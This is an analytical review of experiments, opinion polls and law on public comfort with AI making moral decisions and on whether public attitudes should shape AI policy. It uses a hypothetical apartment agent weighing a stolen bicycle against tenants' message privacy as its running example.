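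The bad record sharply lowered buying intentions for both the AI and the human, but the AI's lead remained almost the same. The AI scored 4.85 to the human's 4.53 without the bad record and 3.49 to 3.19 with it, so the predicted interaction did not appear. Nyilasy and colleagues point out that participants still suspected the human more when both had the same record. That is a reasonable explanation, but it also means the experiment didn't isolate suspicion as the cause. Their account rests mainly on mediation analyses, which have the same weakness here as they do for mind perception.

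The 302 participants in Study 5 used a slider to indicate whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, with 100 as the strongest preference for AI. The average was 46.9 when the job was to apply existing labour standards and 34.5 when it was to define them.

People were clearly more favourable to AI in the compliance role than in the decision-making role, but both averages are below the midpoint of 50. People had a definite preference for the human in decision-making, while the compliance average is close enough to 50 that opinion could easily have been evenly split. Answers about compliance also varied more than they would have if they had been spread evenly along the slider, so many people must have chosen positions near one end or the other.

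These results don't fit easily with the claim that people *prefer* AI for enforcing rules. One possible reason is that the human in the earlier studies was an executive in a company that paid its executives according to profit. In Study 5 the researchers removed the word "executive" and called the human Everett. People may prefer the AI mainly when the human has an obvious temptation to cheat, and may have no strong preference otherwise.

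The participants' explanations support the distinction between the roles. In the compliance group, 35% said AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the decision-making group. About half the decision-making group, compared with a third of the compliance group, said moral situations need a human because they involve emotion, subjectivity or complexity.

### What this suggests about property and privacy

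The same pattern may hold when property conflicts with privacy. People may accept a machine that enforces a settled rule, such as one that allows it to search the log after a theft but not open the messages, and reject one that decides for itself how much privacy to give up to recover a stolen bicycle. This is an inference, because none of these experiments involved searching anyone's messages.

The findings may not fully apply to Ana's building. Nearly everyone opposes forced labour, so a shopper who reads about a company enforcing that rule has nothing to object to. The residents might have adopted their rule by a narrow vote, and those who lost may dislike any enforcement of it, by a machine or by the manager. A shopper also loses nothing when an AI rejects a supplier, while the neighbours lose some privacy every time the agent opens the log.

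Nyilasy and colleagues accept that compliance can involve discretion when a rule is ambiguous or norms compete, as with the half-owned bicycle. Residents who approved of an agent that enforces the rules may feel misled when they learn that it also decides what counts as theft. A landlord could exploit this by telling tenants that the agent "only applies the house rules" while keeping those rules so vague that it can decide almost anything.

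Research on machine ethics has mostly avoided conflicts of this kind. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest this may be because values such as privacy and dignity are hard to quantify, so trade-offs between them are hard to test. Psychologists have mostly studied how people allocate scarce resources, such as kidneys or safety on the road, where researchers can count the people who gain and lose. The stakes in Ana's case can't be counted this way, but an experimenter could at least vary the value of the bicycle and the number of messages.

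### Advice with and without a label

People often rate a machine's moral advice highly when they don't know where it came from. In 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had a representative sample of 299 American adults rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them the source. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When later asked to identify the source, participants did better than chance, perhaps because GPT-4's answers seemed too good to have come from a person.

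In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These ratings show that people find the machine's advice persuasive, but not that it is right. People can also admire advice without wanting its author to have the power to act on it.

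In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) told people in Britain that advice came from either human experts or artificial moral advisors. In their first study, 1,008 people considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find everyone hiding in a cellar. The advice was the same under both labels, but participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to trust it on other issues, and would blame someone more for following its advice.

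They also distrusted advice based on utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most good overall. Their distrust was clearest when the plan used one person's death to save others, as with the baby. They were more comfortable with redirecting poisonous gas away from several patients and towards one person. That difference partly reflects which advice they agreed with. But after the researchers accounted for agreement, participants still trusted utilitarian advisors less in both kinds of case, whether the advisor was human or artificial.

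When participants agreed with a human, they tended to expect more agreement later, but good advice from an AI looked more like a fluke to them. Ana's neighbours might therefore approve of the agent's first ten decisions without becoming much more willing to trust the eleventh.

People might distrust an agent that justified reading forty people's messages by the total benefit to the building, both because it is a machine and because its reasoning is utilitarian. It would probably sound better if it talked about duties and consent. But a company that learned this from the research could change the explanation without changing the decision, so a reassuring explanation isn't evidence of a better judgement.

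Distrust doesn't always stop people from following a machine's advice. Myers and Everett describe an earlier experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which participants read the same ChatGPT advice about sacrificing one person to save others, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or a human advisor. The advice shifted their moral judgements equally under both labels. A manager who says he doesn't trust the agent may therefore still be influenced by its advice.

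### When people delegate in order to cheat

People may also accept a machine's involvement because it makes dishonesty easier. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that delegating a task to AI can increase dishonesty. In their main task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. When they could instead have a machine report for them and give it a general goal, anywhere between accuracy and maximum profit, only 12% to 16% were honest.

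Setting a general goal lets people profit from a lie without telling it or explicitly asking for it. The landlord could similarly instruct the agent to "keep theft as low as possible" without writing "read the tenants' mail". If the agent did read the mail, he could say that he hadn't asked it to.

This affects how to interpret Hüholt's finding that people were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another person. Some of that willingness may come from trust in the machine's impartiality, and some from the hope that it will do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. We can't determine how much each motive contributes from Hüholt's result or from a die-rolling game.

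The residents' written rule offers some protection, because somebody had to state openly what the agent may open and when. Anyone who wants the agent to read the messages would have to propose it to the neighbours. In Köbis's experiments, too, people cheated less when they had to give the machine explicit rules than when they could set a vague goal.

### From online stories to a real building

Most of this evidence comes from people who read a short scenario on a screen and then moved a slider or ticked a box. Bigman and Gray paid participants 20 or 30 cents for many of their questionnaires. They excluded people who failed simple comprehension questions, and low pay doesn't mean the answers were careless, but this is a quick way to ask people whether a machine should make life-and-death decisions.

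The participants also had nothing at stake. A person may approve a log search in an imaginary building but be less willing once she learns that the log shows when her own visitors leave. Ana might be more willing to approve a search after a theft. Researchers who ask only neutral observers will miss the reactions of the people whose rights are in conflict.

Another problem with older studies is that participants were judging an older idea of AI. CompNet appeared as a picture of a supercomputer, and several stories called the machine a "statistics-based computer system". Someone who has since discussed a family quarrel with a chatbot may picture something different. Greater familiarity could reduce the aversion, or increase it if the chatbot gave bad advice. Culture may matter as well. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) reviewed 36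 studies and found that cultural context and humanlike behaviour affect whether people see a machine as a moral agent. Bigman and Gray also warned that their North American results might not hold in a country such as Japan.

Finally, asking people whether they intend to buy shoes from an invented company, or how much they disapprove of an agent on a five-point scale, doesn't measure whether they would buy the shoes or refuse to live with the agent. A field study could follow several buildings for a year, with the residents' rule applied by an agent in some and by a manager in others. Besides asking people what they thought, the researchers could count how many appealed, how many stopped sending messages through the building's app and, if residents could vote to switch the agent off, how many voted to do so.

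## What surveys show about public comfort with machine autonomy

Pollsters ask a cross-section of the public shorter, more general questions than psychologists do. Polls can show how common an attitude is across a country, which an experiment on a few hundred paid volunteers can't, but they reveal much less about what causes it.

### Trust in AI's ethical decisions

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult US citizens between 31 March and 2 April and asked how much they trusted AI to "make ethical decisions". Only 23% said a great deal or a fair amount, while 64% said not much or not at all. More of them trusted AI to make unbiased decisions (32%) or provide accurate information (47%), so their trust depended partly on the task.

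YouGov also asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 abilities, with each respondent rating 15 of them. Respondents rated AI lowest on complex ethical decisions, where 58% thought it worse than professionals and 10% thought it better. For judging court cases, 57% thought it worse, and for driving, 54%. Looking a decade ahead, only 41% expected AI to be worse than professional drivers, but 56% still expected it to be worse at ethical decisions.

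Many people apparently expect engineers to fix AI's bad driving but not its bad ethics. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar difference in how opinions have changed. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven points, while the share who think it gives worse hiring recommendations hardly changed.

These surveys don't measure how good AI is at ethics. In the experiment by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above a newspaper ethicist's. The comparison with professionals is also vague, because people can easily picture a professional driver but not someone who makes ethical decisions for a living. Some respondents may have thought of a judge and others of a priest.

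*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults about generative AI, which produces text or images. About 20% agreed at least somewhat that these systems can distinguish right from wrong, and 56% disagreed. About 22% agreed that the systems can make the right decisions without human supervision. The University of Wisconsin–Madison published the results in June 2026, but respondents answered in October 2025, so they were judging older models. Still, two surveys with different wording found that only about one American in five had much confidence in AI's ethical judgement.

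About 65% of the same respondents agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Since 56% had denied that the systems can tell right from wrong, at least a fifth of the sample must have given both answers. That is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's view that only something we can properly blame can be responsible. Many respondents probably meant that the company behind the system should be held liable, but had no way to say so in their answer. A landlord shouldn't cite this result as public support for blaming the agent.

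### Letting AI help and letting it decide

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults, conducted between 5 July and 1 August 2026, that gives a better idea of what people would allow AI to do than measures of distrust can. It covered hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of these without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% would keep it out of the decision entirely.

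An advisory role was more popular, but only about 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final decision, and 26% would let it assist with parole. In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment, by contrast, most people chose a doctor advised by a computer. Patients can readily see how a second opinion might help them, but job applicants may see AI advice only as another way to be rejected.

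The Rutgers researchers used a non-probability sample, meaning that they did not choose respondents at random. An online market research company recruited people to fill quotas for characteristics such as age and region, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the country. Weighting can't correct for every difference between people who take online surveys and everyone else. If survey takers are more at ease with technology, true support for machine decisions could be even lower. Still, the result fits Pew Research Center's 2023 *Americans' views on use of AI in hiring*, which found that a large majority opposed AI making the final hiring decision, while views on AI reviewing applications were more mixed.

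Party politics also affects the answers. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said so. Both parties' voters had access to the same improving models, so a change in AI's competence can't explain why their opinions moved in opposite directions.

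Public comfort with AI depends heavily on the task. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 how large a role AI should play in various areas. Most people were willing to give it some part, even if only a minor one, in weather forecasts (74%), in the search for financial crimes (70%) and in identifying suspects in a crime (61%). But 73% wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds wanted it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in love.

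Searching for financial crimes involves values as well as technical work, because it means going through the records of people who have stolen nothing. Public support for using AI in such searches therefore doesn't show that people accept AI for technical work and reject it where values are involved. The survey question also included the purpose of the search but left out what it would expose. Most Americans might approve of Ana's request if it were described as "identifying suspects in a crime" but not if it were described as reading forty people's private messages, though both descriptions are fair.

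### How wording changes the answers in healthcare

Healthcare best shows the effect of wording because several pollsters asked about it in 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) describes the most detailed survey. Between 22 and 28 June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults about eight tasks. For each, people could accept AI on its own, accept it with a final review by a human, or reject it.

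Among respondents, 26% would let AI translate for a patient on its own, 52% wanted a human to review the result, and 12% wanted no AI. About half or more would accept AI analysing and explaining scans and laboratory tests with human review. Only 5% would let AI decide insurance claims alone, and 46% wanted it to have no part in those decisions.

Deciding an insurance claim is the closest of these tasks to a conflict between two parties' interests, because the patient's gain comes from money other people have paid in. But people who reject AI for this task may be objecting to the insurer rather than to the AI. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) reports that at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies handle healthcare AI. Ana's neighbours might likewise accept an agent they had chosen themselves but reject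 the same agent if the landlord installed it.

Other pollsters asked different questions about medical decisions. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey that mentioned a clinician's power to overrule the machine. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports whom 1,000 adults would trust with their medicines. Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and asked them to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans.

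| Source | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yam and colleagues | Their doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable |
| Vaidya, on Gallup | AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | Over half comfortable |
| Verasight | Whom they would trust to adjust their medicines | 63% only a human |
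| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whom they would rely on to read scans if AI were more accurate | 81% AI and a human, 14% a human alone, 3% AI alone |

Gallup's question gave the machine more power than Pew's did, since the AI made the decision instead of helping a doctor, yet more people were comfortable with it. The most likely reason is that Gallup mentioned the override, while Pew left people to imagine how much the doctor would rely on the machine. The two surveys also differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the mention of an override. A pollster could measure the effect of the wording by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

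People wanted a human involved in reading scans even when told that AI was more accurate than a human. This may be sensible rather than a refusal to accept evidence. An AI that makes fewer mistakes than a radiologist may still make different ones, so the two together could catch more than either alone. They could also do worse than the AI alone, as when the probation officers in Huq's example overrode a more accurate tool. Respondents weren't told whether the AI was more accurate than a human and AI working together.

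The options offered also had a large effect on people's answers. In one of Bigman and Gray's experiments, most participants chose the computer over the doctor when its record was clearly better. Only 3% of the Quinnipiac University Poll sample chose AI alone, but they could choose both, and most people do when there is no extra charge. Respondents didn't have to say how much a human check was worth, whereas a hospital has to pay for the radiologist's time and Ana's landlord has to pay the manager.

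Trusting a machine, allowing it to decide and preferring it to the alternative are therefore separate matters. One of Ana's neighbours might trust the agent to match key fobs to doors, refuse to let it open messages, and still prefer it to a manager who gossips. A landlord who asked only about that preference could report the neighbour as a supporter of the agent and miss her objection to it opening messages.

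### Using AI without trusting it

Many people who distrust AI also use it. In the Rutgers survey, 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Nearly half of the daily users said they were worried about it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time.

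In healthcare, where the stakes are higher, people also use AI despite their doubts about it. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) covers an Ohio State University survey of 1,007 adults. The share open to AI as part of their healthcare had fallen from 52% in 2024 to 42%, yet 51% had used AI to help make important health decisions without consulting a professional. A West Health and Gallup survey found that only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of AI's health information.

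In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% of respondents said they would not take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks. One could argue that people's behavior is better evidence than their poll answers, and that they must trust AI more than they admit. Their use of AI is some evidence of trust, since few people would act on medical advice they thought worthless. But someone who asks a chatbot about a rash still makes the final decision and can check the answer, ignore it or see a doctor later, which is different from working under an AI that has power over them.

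Heavy use of chatbots is therefore poor evidence that people would accept the agent in Ana's building. A neighbour may happily describe his illness to a chatbot, where he chooses what to reveal, and still object when the agent reads his message to his sister about it.

Familiarity doesn't reliably make people comfortable either. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that young Americans interact with AI more regularly than older ones. But the *Appendix* to the healthcare survey (Pasquini et al., 2026) shows that 23% of adults under 30 were comfortable with their doctor using AI for diagnoses and treatments, compared with 34% of those aged 65 or over. Women were less comfortable than men (24% compared with 36%). If AI becomes more common in apartment buildings, we can't assume that objections will fade as the present residents get used to it or younger ones move in.

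### Face recognition in shops

The surveys on AI making ethical decisions and having the final say are all American. In Britain and Australia, the closest evidence comes from questions about face recognition in shops, which involve a conflict between property and privacy, though the pollsters do not describe it that way.

In The Harris Poll UK's *Brits demand tougher crackdown as shoplifting surges, with 85% backing store bans*, 77% of 1,000 adults supported using face recognition and AI to alert staff to repeat offenders. Biometric Update's *Australian Retail Council says shoppers in favor of facial recognition* describes an Australian poll for a retail industry body in which more than 80% supported using the technology to identify people who had assaulted staff or threatened them with a weapon, and three-quarters supported it for repeat serious offenders. Support was somewhat weaker in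 a British grocery chain's own survey, described in Biometric Update's *Retailers attempt to bridge disconnect on facial recognition to fight theft*, where close to two-thirds of its customers backed identifying repeat offenders and more than half backed using the technology to deter violence.

Other polls give the opposite impression. Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance, cites a survey in *Retailers must respect rights of shoppers with use of facial recognition surveillance* (2026) in which most UK shoppers were uncomfortable with retailers using face recognition and similar technology to prevent shoplifting. *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught by 'Big Brother' facial recognition tech* (McDonald, 2026) reports a poll on police use of the technology, in which more than three in five people feared it would wrongly implicate them and almost 60%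 saw it as a step towards a surveillance state.

These results can both be true. If 77% of a population support the cameras and more than half feel uncomfortable with them, then more than 27% do both (77 plus 50, minus 100). A shopper can dislike having her face scanned and still think the shop should do it, as she might with an airport search.

The wording of the questions also explains part of the difference. A question about alerting staff to repeat offenders mentions only the people the shop wants to catch and leaves out everyone else whose face the system scans, as at Bunnings. A question about being wrongly caught mentions the harm from errors but leaves out the violence and theft. Retailers and privacy campaigners can therefore each cite a genuine poll that supports their position.

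Public comfort also depends on the setting. Tarre (2026), in *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition*, describes a survey of 2,000 British adults in which 81% favoured face recognition at the border and 73% favoured it for the police and security forces, with weaker support for shops and schools. People may think a border guard has a better reason to look at them than a shop does, or they may trust the state more than a retailer with the pictures, but the percentages alone don't show which explanation is right.

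Support also differs between groups. In *Public Support for the Use of Facial Recognition Technology to Prevent Credit Card Fraud* (2026), a study of retail use, Black respondents were less supportive than other racial and ethnic groups, while older men were more supportive. If some shoppers expect staff to stop them by mistake more often than others, they have more at stake, but a national percentage weights every answer equally.

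### The conflict that the surveys leave out

None of these surveys had respondents choose between one person's property and another person's privacy, or say who should make that choice. Some came close. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, Americans split 45% to 44% on whether the military should use AI in surveillance for security purposes, but the question didn't mention whose privacy would suffer. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK* explored what might make supporters reconsider and opponents become more accepting. That is a better way to learn what people care about than counting each side, though the study concerns the police and not a machine that weighs rights.

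Because trust in AI's ethical decisions is low, most people would probably want a human to make the final decision on Ana's request. But we can't tell which of the two rights people value more by comparing support for catching thieves in one survey with worry about privacy in another. In the Pew survey on healthcare, 51% expected AI to make the privacy of health information worse, but Pew didn't ask them what they would accept in return for less privacy.

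Existing surveys often combine the question of whether an action is justified with the question of who should decide. Someone who says that AI should not search the messages may think that the manager should, or that nobody should. Pollsters could describe the theft and the proposed search, ask whether the search is justified, and only then ask whether the agent, the manager, or the manager with the agent's advice should decide. They could also ask a random half of the sample to imagine being Ana and the other half to imagine being a neighbour. If support for the search were much lower in the second group, the overall percentage would be better evidence of how many people pictured themselves as the victim than of which right should prevail.

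Existing survey questions also don't separate the power to approve from the power to refuse. Fewer than one in ten respondents would give AI the final decision, but they were considering cases such as parole, where either answer can do serious harm. An agent that can refuse a search but not approve one has only one of these powers. People who reject a machine that makes the final decision might well accept one that can only refuse, and pollsters could test this by adding one question.

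## How public attitudes might shape AI policy

Surveys show that few Americans would let AI make the final decision on a loan or a parole request, and a legislator who sees them may want to ban AI from making such decisions. Whether the surveys are a good reason for a ban depends on why public attitudes should count. Suppose the council in Ana's city is debating a bill that would stop buildings' software from opening tenants' messages without a person's approval, and 80% of residents support it.

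### Three views of what the 80% are worth

The council might treat the 80% as evidence of people's interests, since tenants know how a stranger reading their mail would affect them and a council member who owns a house may not. Or the council might think it needs the residents' consent, because nobody can legitimately hold power over people who refuse it, even if their reasons are poor. A cynical council would see residents' attitudes only as a limit on what it can pass and still win the next election, not as relevant to what it ought to pass.

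All three views favour the bill, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A system that saves lives is a better test. Suppose a country's emergency service uses software that sends out ambulances without waiting for a human dispatcher. The software saves 200 lives a year, but most people want to ban it because they don't think a machine should decide who gets help first.

If attitudes are evidence of people's interests, this dislike shows that the software would make people uneasy, but it is little guide to the value of 200 lives. The people the software would save don't know who they are, and few respondents will have seen the figure of 200. Many of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer once they could compare its success rate with a doctor's. An attitude that would change if people learned the facts is weak evidence of what is good for them, so on this view the ban looks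 like a mistake.

The argument from consent is harder to dismiss. Like Danaher, the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks good results alone don't make power legitimate. He argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that the people who exercise power must also have the authority to do so, and in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that citizens must be able to determine whether they have that authority. By that standard, an emergency service would be wrong to install the software secretly, even if the software saved 200 people. Lazar also asks, in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), on what basis AI labs consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology.

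A patient who refuses an operation decides only for herself, but a majority that bans the software also decides for people who would want the faster ambulance. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that a law without public support can still be legitimate if the public took part in making it, for example by electing the people who wrote it. Consent is therefore a good reason to give people control over who installs such software and who can remove it, but a poor reason to let a poll block it.

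Even a government that gave public attitudes no moral weight would have to plan for them. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives this as a reason to study attitudes, which help predict how elections could shape AI rules. Savulescu and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of people wanted driverless cars to save the most lives in a crash, but people also said they would be less likely to buy a driverless car if the government required this, and safer cars can't save lives if nobody buys them. But if a government treats attitudes *only* as a constraint, a clever advertising campaign is as good as a sound argument, since either would remove the obstacle.

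### First reactions and considered judgements

Someone who cares about the 200 lives may reply that the emergency service should consult informed opinion rather than first reactions. People do have a lot to learn about AI. When Rutgers researchers asked Americans to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, about what random guessing would produce, and daily AI users scored 49%.

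The American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that the public could know enough to settle expert questions. In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan sees merit in this view but argues that experts alone can't dictate what a society's values should be. An engineer can tell the residents of Ana's building how reliable the door log is, but not how much privacy a bicycle is worth to them.

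Savulescu and colleagues propose a way to use both kinds of knowledge. Policymakers first screen the survey data by discarding answers that change with the wording or the respondent's mood, checking that people understood the question and, where possible, comparing what people say with what they do. They then test the remaining attitudes against several ethical theories. An attitude gains weight if theories that disagree about much else support it. If most reasonable theories reject an attitude, policymakers should drop it, however popular it is.

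The paper compares the answers that visitors to the Moral Machine website gave about car crashes with moral theories. Visitors preferred to spare more people rather than fewer. Utilitarians support this preference, and so do contractualists, who ask what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be. Visitors also tended to spare women over men, but neither theory gives a reason for that. In general, Savulescu and colleagues want public attitudes to have much more influence where reasonable people disagree about morality than where ethicists broadly agree.

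In Ana's building, Nozick's side constraints and Alexy's formula both count against reading forty people's messages to find a bicycle, so a majority in favour should carry little weight. Searching one night's log is harder to judge, so the residents' preferences could legitimately decide the matter.

The method is least helpful when some theories support a common attitude and others oppose it. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready recipe for this, and the later *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* still describes deciding whether to revise the theory or the intuition as "work to be done". The ambulance software may be such a case. If people still objected after learning about the 200 lives, utilitarians would want to overrule them, but someone who shares Lazar's view of authority might not. A fairly small group of policymakers would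 then have to choose, and voters who distrust them could think the procedure only appears to take the public's views into account.

### What people conclude after deliberating

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent four days discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, received 734 completed questionnaires and found 177 people willing to attend. They then held a weighted lottery so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics.

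The members heard from experts and politicians, then voted on proposals. The final 20 included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. In their closing remarks, the members called AI a "good servant, bad master", opposed letting it decide for them and asked for limits on its power to decide by itself. Yet on average they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start.

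Learning about AI apparently made these people like it more without making them want it to decide for them. This is weak evidence against the idea that aversion to AI decisions is merely ignorance. The group was small, there was no comparison group, and the host was an AI research centre whose own professor gave the introductory lecture, although members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. The organisers also didn't ask members to choose between having a human decide and saving more lives.

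A forum held the same month dealt with AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups online. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but they were open to the riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as having to ask for approval before finalising an action.

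Neither exercise covered a conflict between two people's rights. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* describes a parliamentary committee's recommendation to hold a citizens' assembly on AI, which could consider a case like Ana's. The design in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* would be worth copying. It compared 254 people who deliberated about Colorado's AI law with 340 who did not, and a control group like this helps to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that month's news.

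### What the law requires

Existing law mostly asks for what the people in these forums wanted, which is a human somewhere in the process.

| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | No such decision unless a contract needs it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents | In force, with changes under negotiation |
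| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Notice, and a chance to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the decision | Law |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Weapons that select and attack targets on their own | Not yet written | Experts have two years to draft them |
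| Manchester Compact | AI in general | Human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents | British proposal for 2027 |

Britain has relaxed its rule the most. It used to have the same Article 22 as the EU, but the 2025 Act generally allows automated decisions if the safeguards are in place. The Act keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

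The European Commission proposed a smaller move in the same direction in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this shifted Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By early 2026, a draft by the member states' governments had dropped the redesign, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The current Article 22 applies in the meantime.

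A separate amendment to the AI Act itself postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Companies need not comply with Article 14 until those dates.

None of the rules in the table restricts moral judgement as such. Article 22 depends on how a decision affects someone, so it covers an automatic loan refusal based only on arithmetic. It might not cover the decision by the agent in Ana's building when weighing her bicycle against her neighbours' messages, because it is unclear whether opening a message has a "legal or similarly significant" effect. Evicting someone over the message's contents would have such an effect. Article 14 depends on the area of use, and managing an apartment building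 is not on the AI Act's list. The weapons rules would cover some of the gravest moral decisions, but only in war.

Article 22 can apply even when the agent only advises. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same could be true of the agent's recommendations if a manager follows nearly all of them, at least where the effects on tenants are serious enough.

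Some narrower rules come closer to restricting moral judgement. A 1978 French law forbade courts from basing a judgment about someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. The AI Act's preamble states that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. The European ruling on French file-sharers goes further than either by requiring a human reviewer specifically because the reviewer has to balance rights.

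### Whether opinion moved the law

Most Americans want more regulation of AI than they have. In the spring of 2026, 48% told YouGov that AI should be much more regulated, and another 27% said somewhat more. About three-quarters of the people in the Rutgers survey wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed. In September, 86% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

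Congress has passed no general AI law that would meet these demands. Some states and cities require disclosure, with mixed results. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish audits of automated hiring tools and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. Some of the others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, a decision it largely left to employers. Colorado passed a much broader law on automated decisions, then repealed and replaced it, according to a legal update that *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites.

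European AI policy looks more responsive to public attitudes than American policy. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary AI regulations. Proposals that put safety first won more often than those that put innovation first, by 12 percentage points. People also preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies, but this preference was only about a quarter as strong. The EU's approach fits these preferences best and the American approach worst, even among American respondents.

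That finding is about how well laws match public opinion, and a law can match public opinion without being a response to it. Article 22 goes back to a 1995 directive, which was influenced by the French law of 1978, so the opinions found in surveys about chatbots can't explain it. The mismatch in the United States is also smaller than it sounds. Respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint, so many of them would probably accept most kinds of regulation.

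The clearest apparent success for American public opinion came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have blocked state AI laws. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes the senators as agreeing with the majority of Americans, who want regulation. But when YouGov asked about blocking state laws the following spring, 40% of respondents were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% weren't sure, which is closer to an even split than to 99 to 1. Seventeen Republican governors and many state attorneys general had also opposed the provision, and governors are more likely than polls to influence senators.

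Political scientists have long debated how much ordinary voters influence policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), compared public opinion on 1,779 policy questions with what the government then did. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no independent effect. Critics replied that rich and average Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. On AI, however, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation slightly less strongly than everyone else did.

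How much attention voters pay to an issue probably matters a great deal too. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that companies tend to win when voters aren't paying attention. Unlike a ban on state AI laws, the wording of Article 22 didn't make headlines, so the argument over it took place mainly among people whose job is to follow it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) blames technology companies for the proposals, while EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* credits civil society, academics and regulators for the retreat. Both accounts come from campaigners with a stake in the dispute, and neither gives the general public much of a role.

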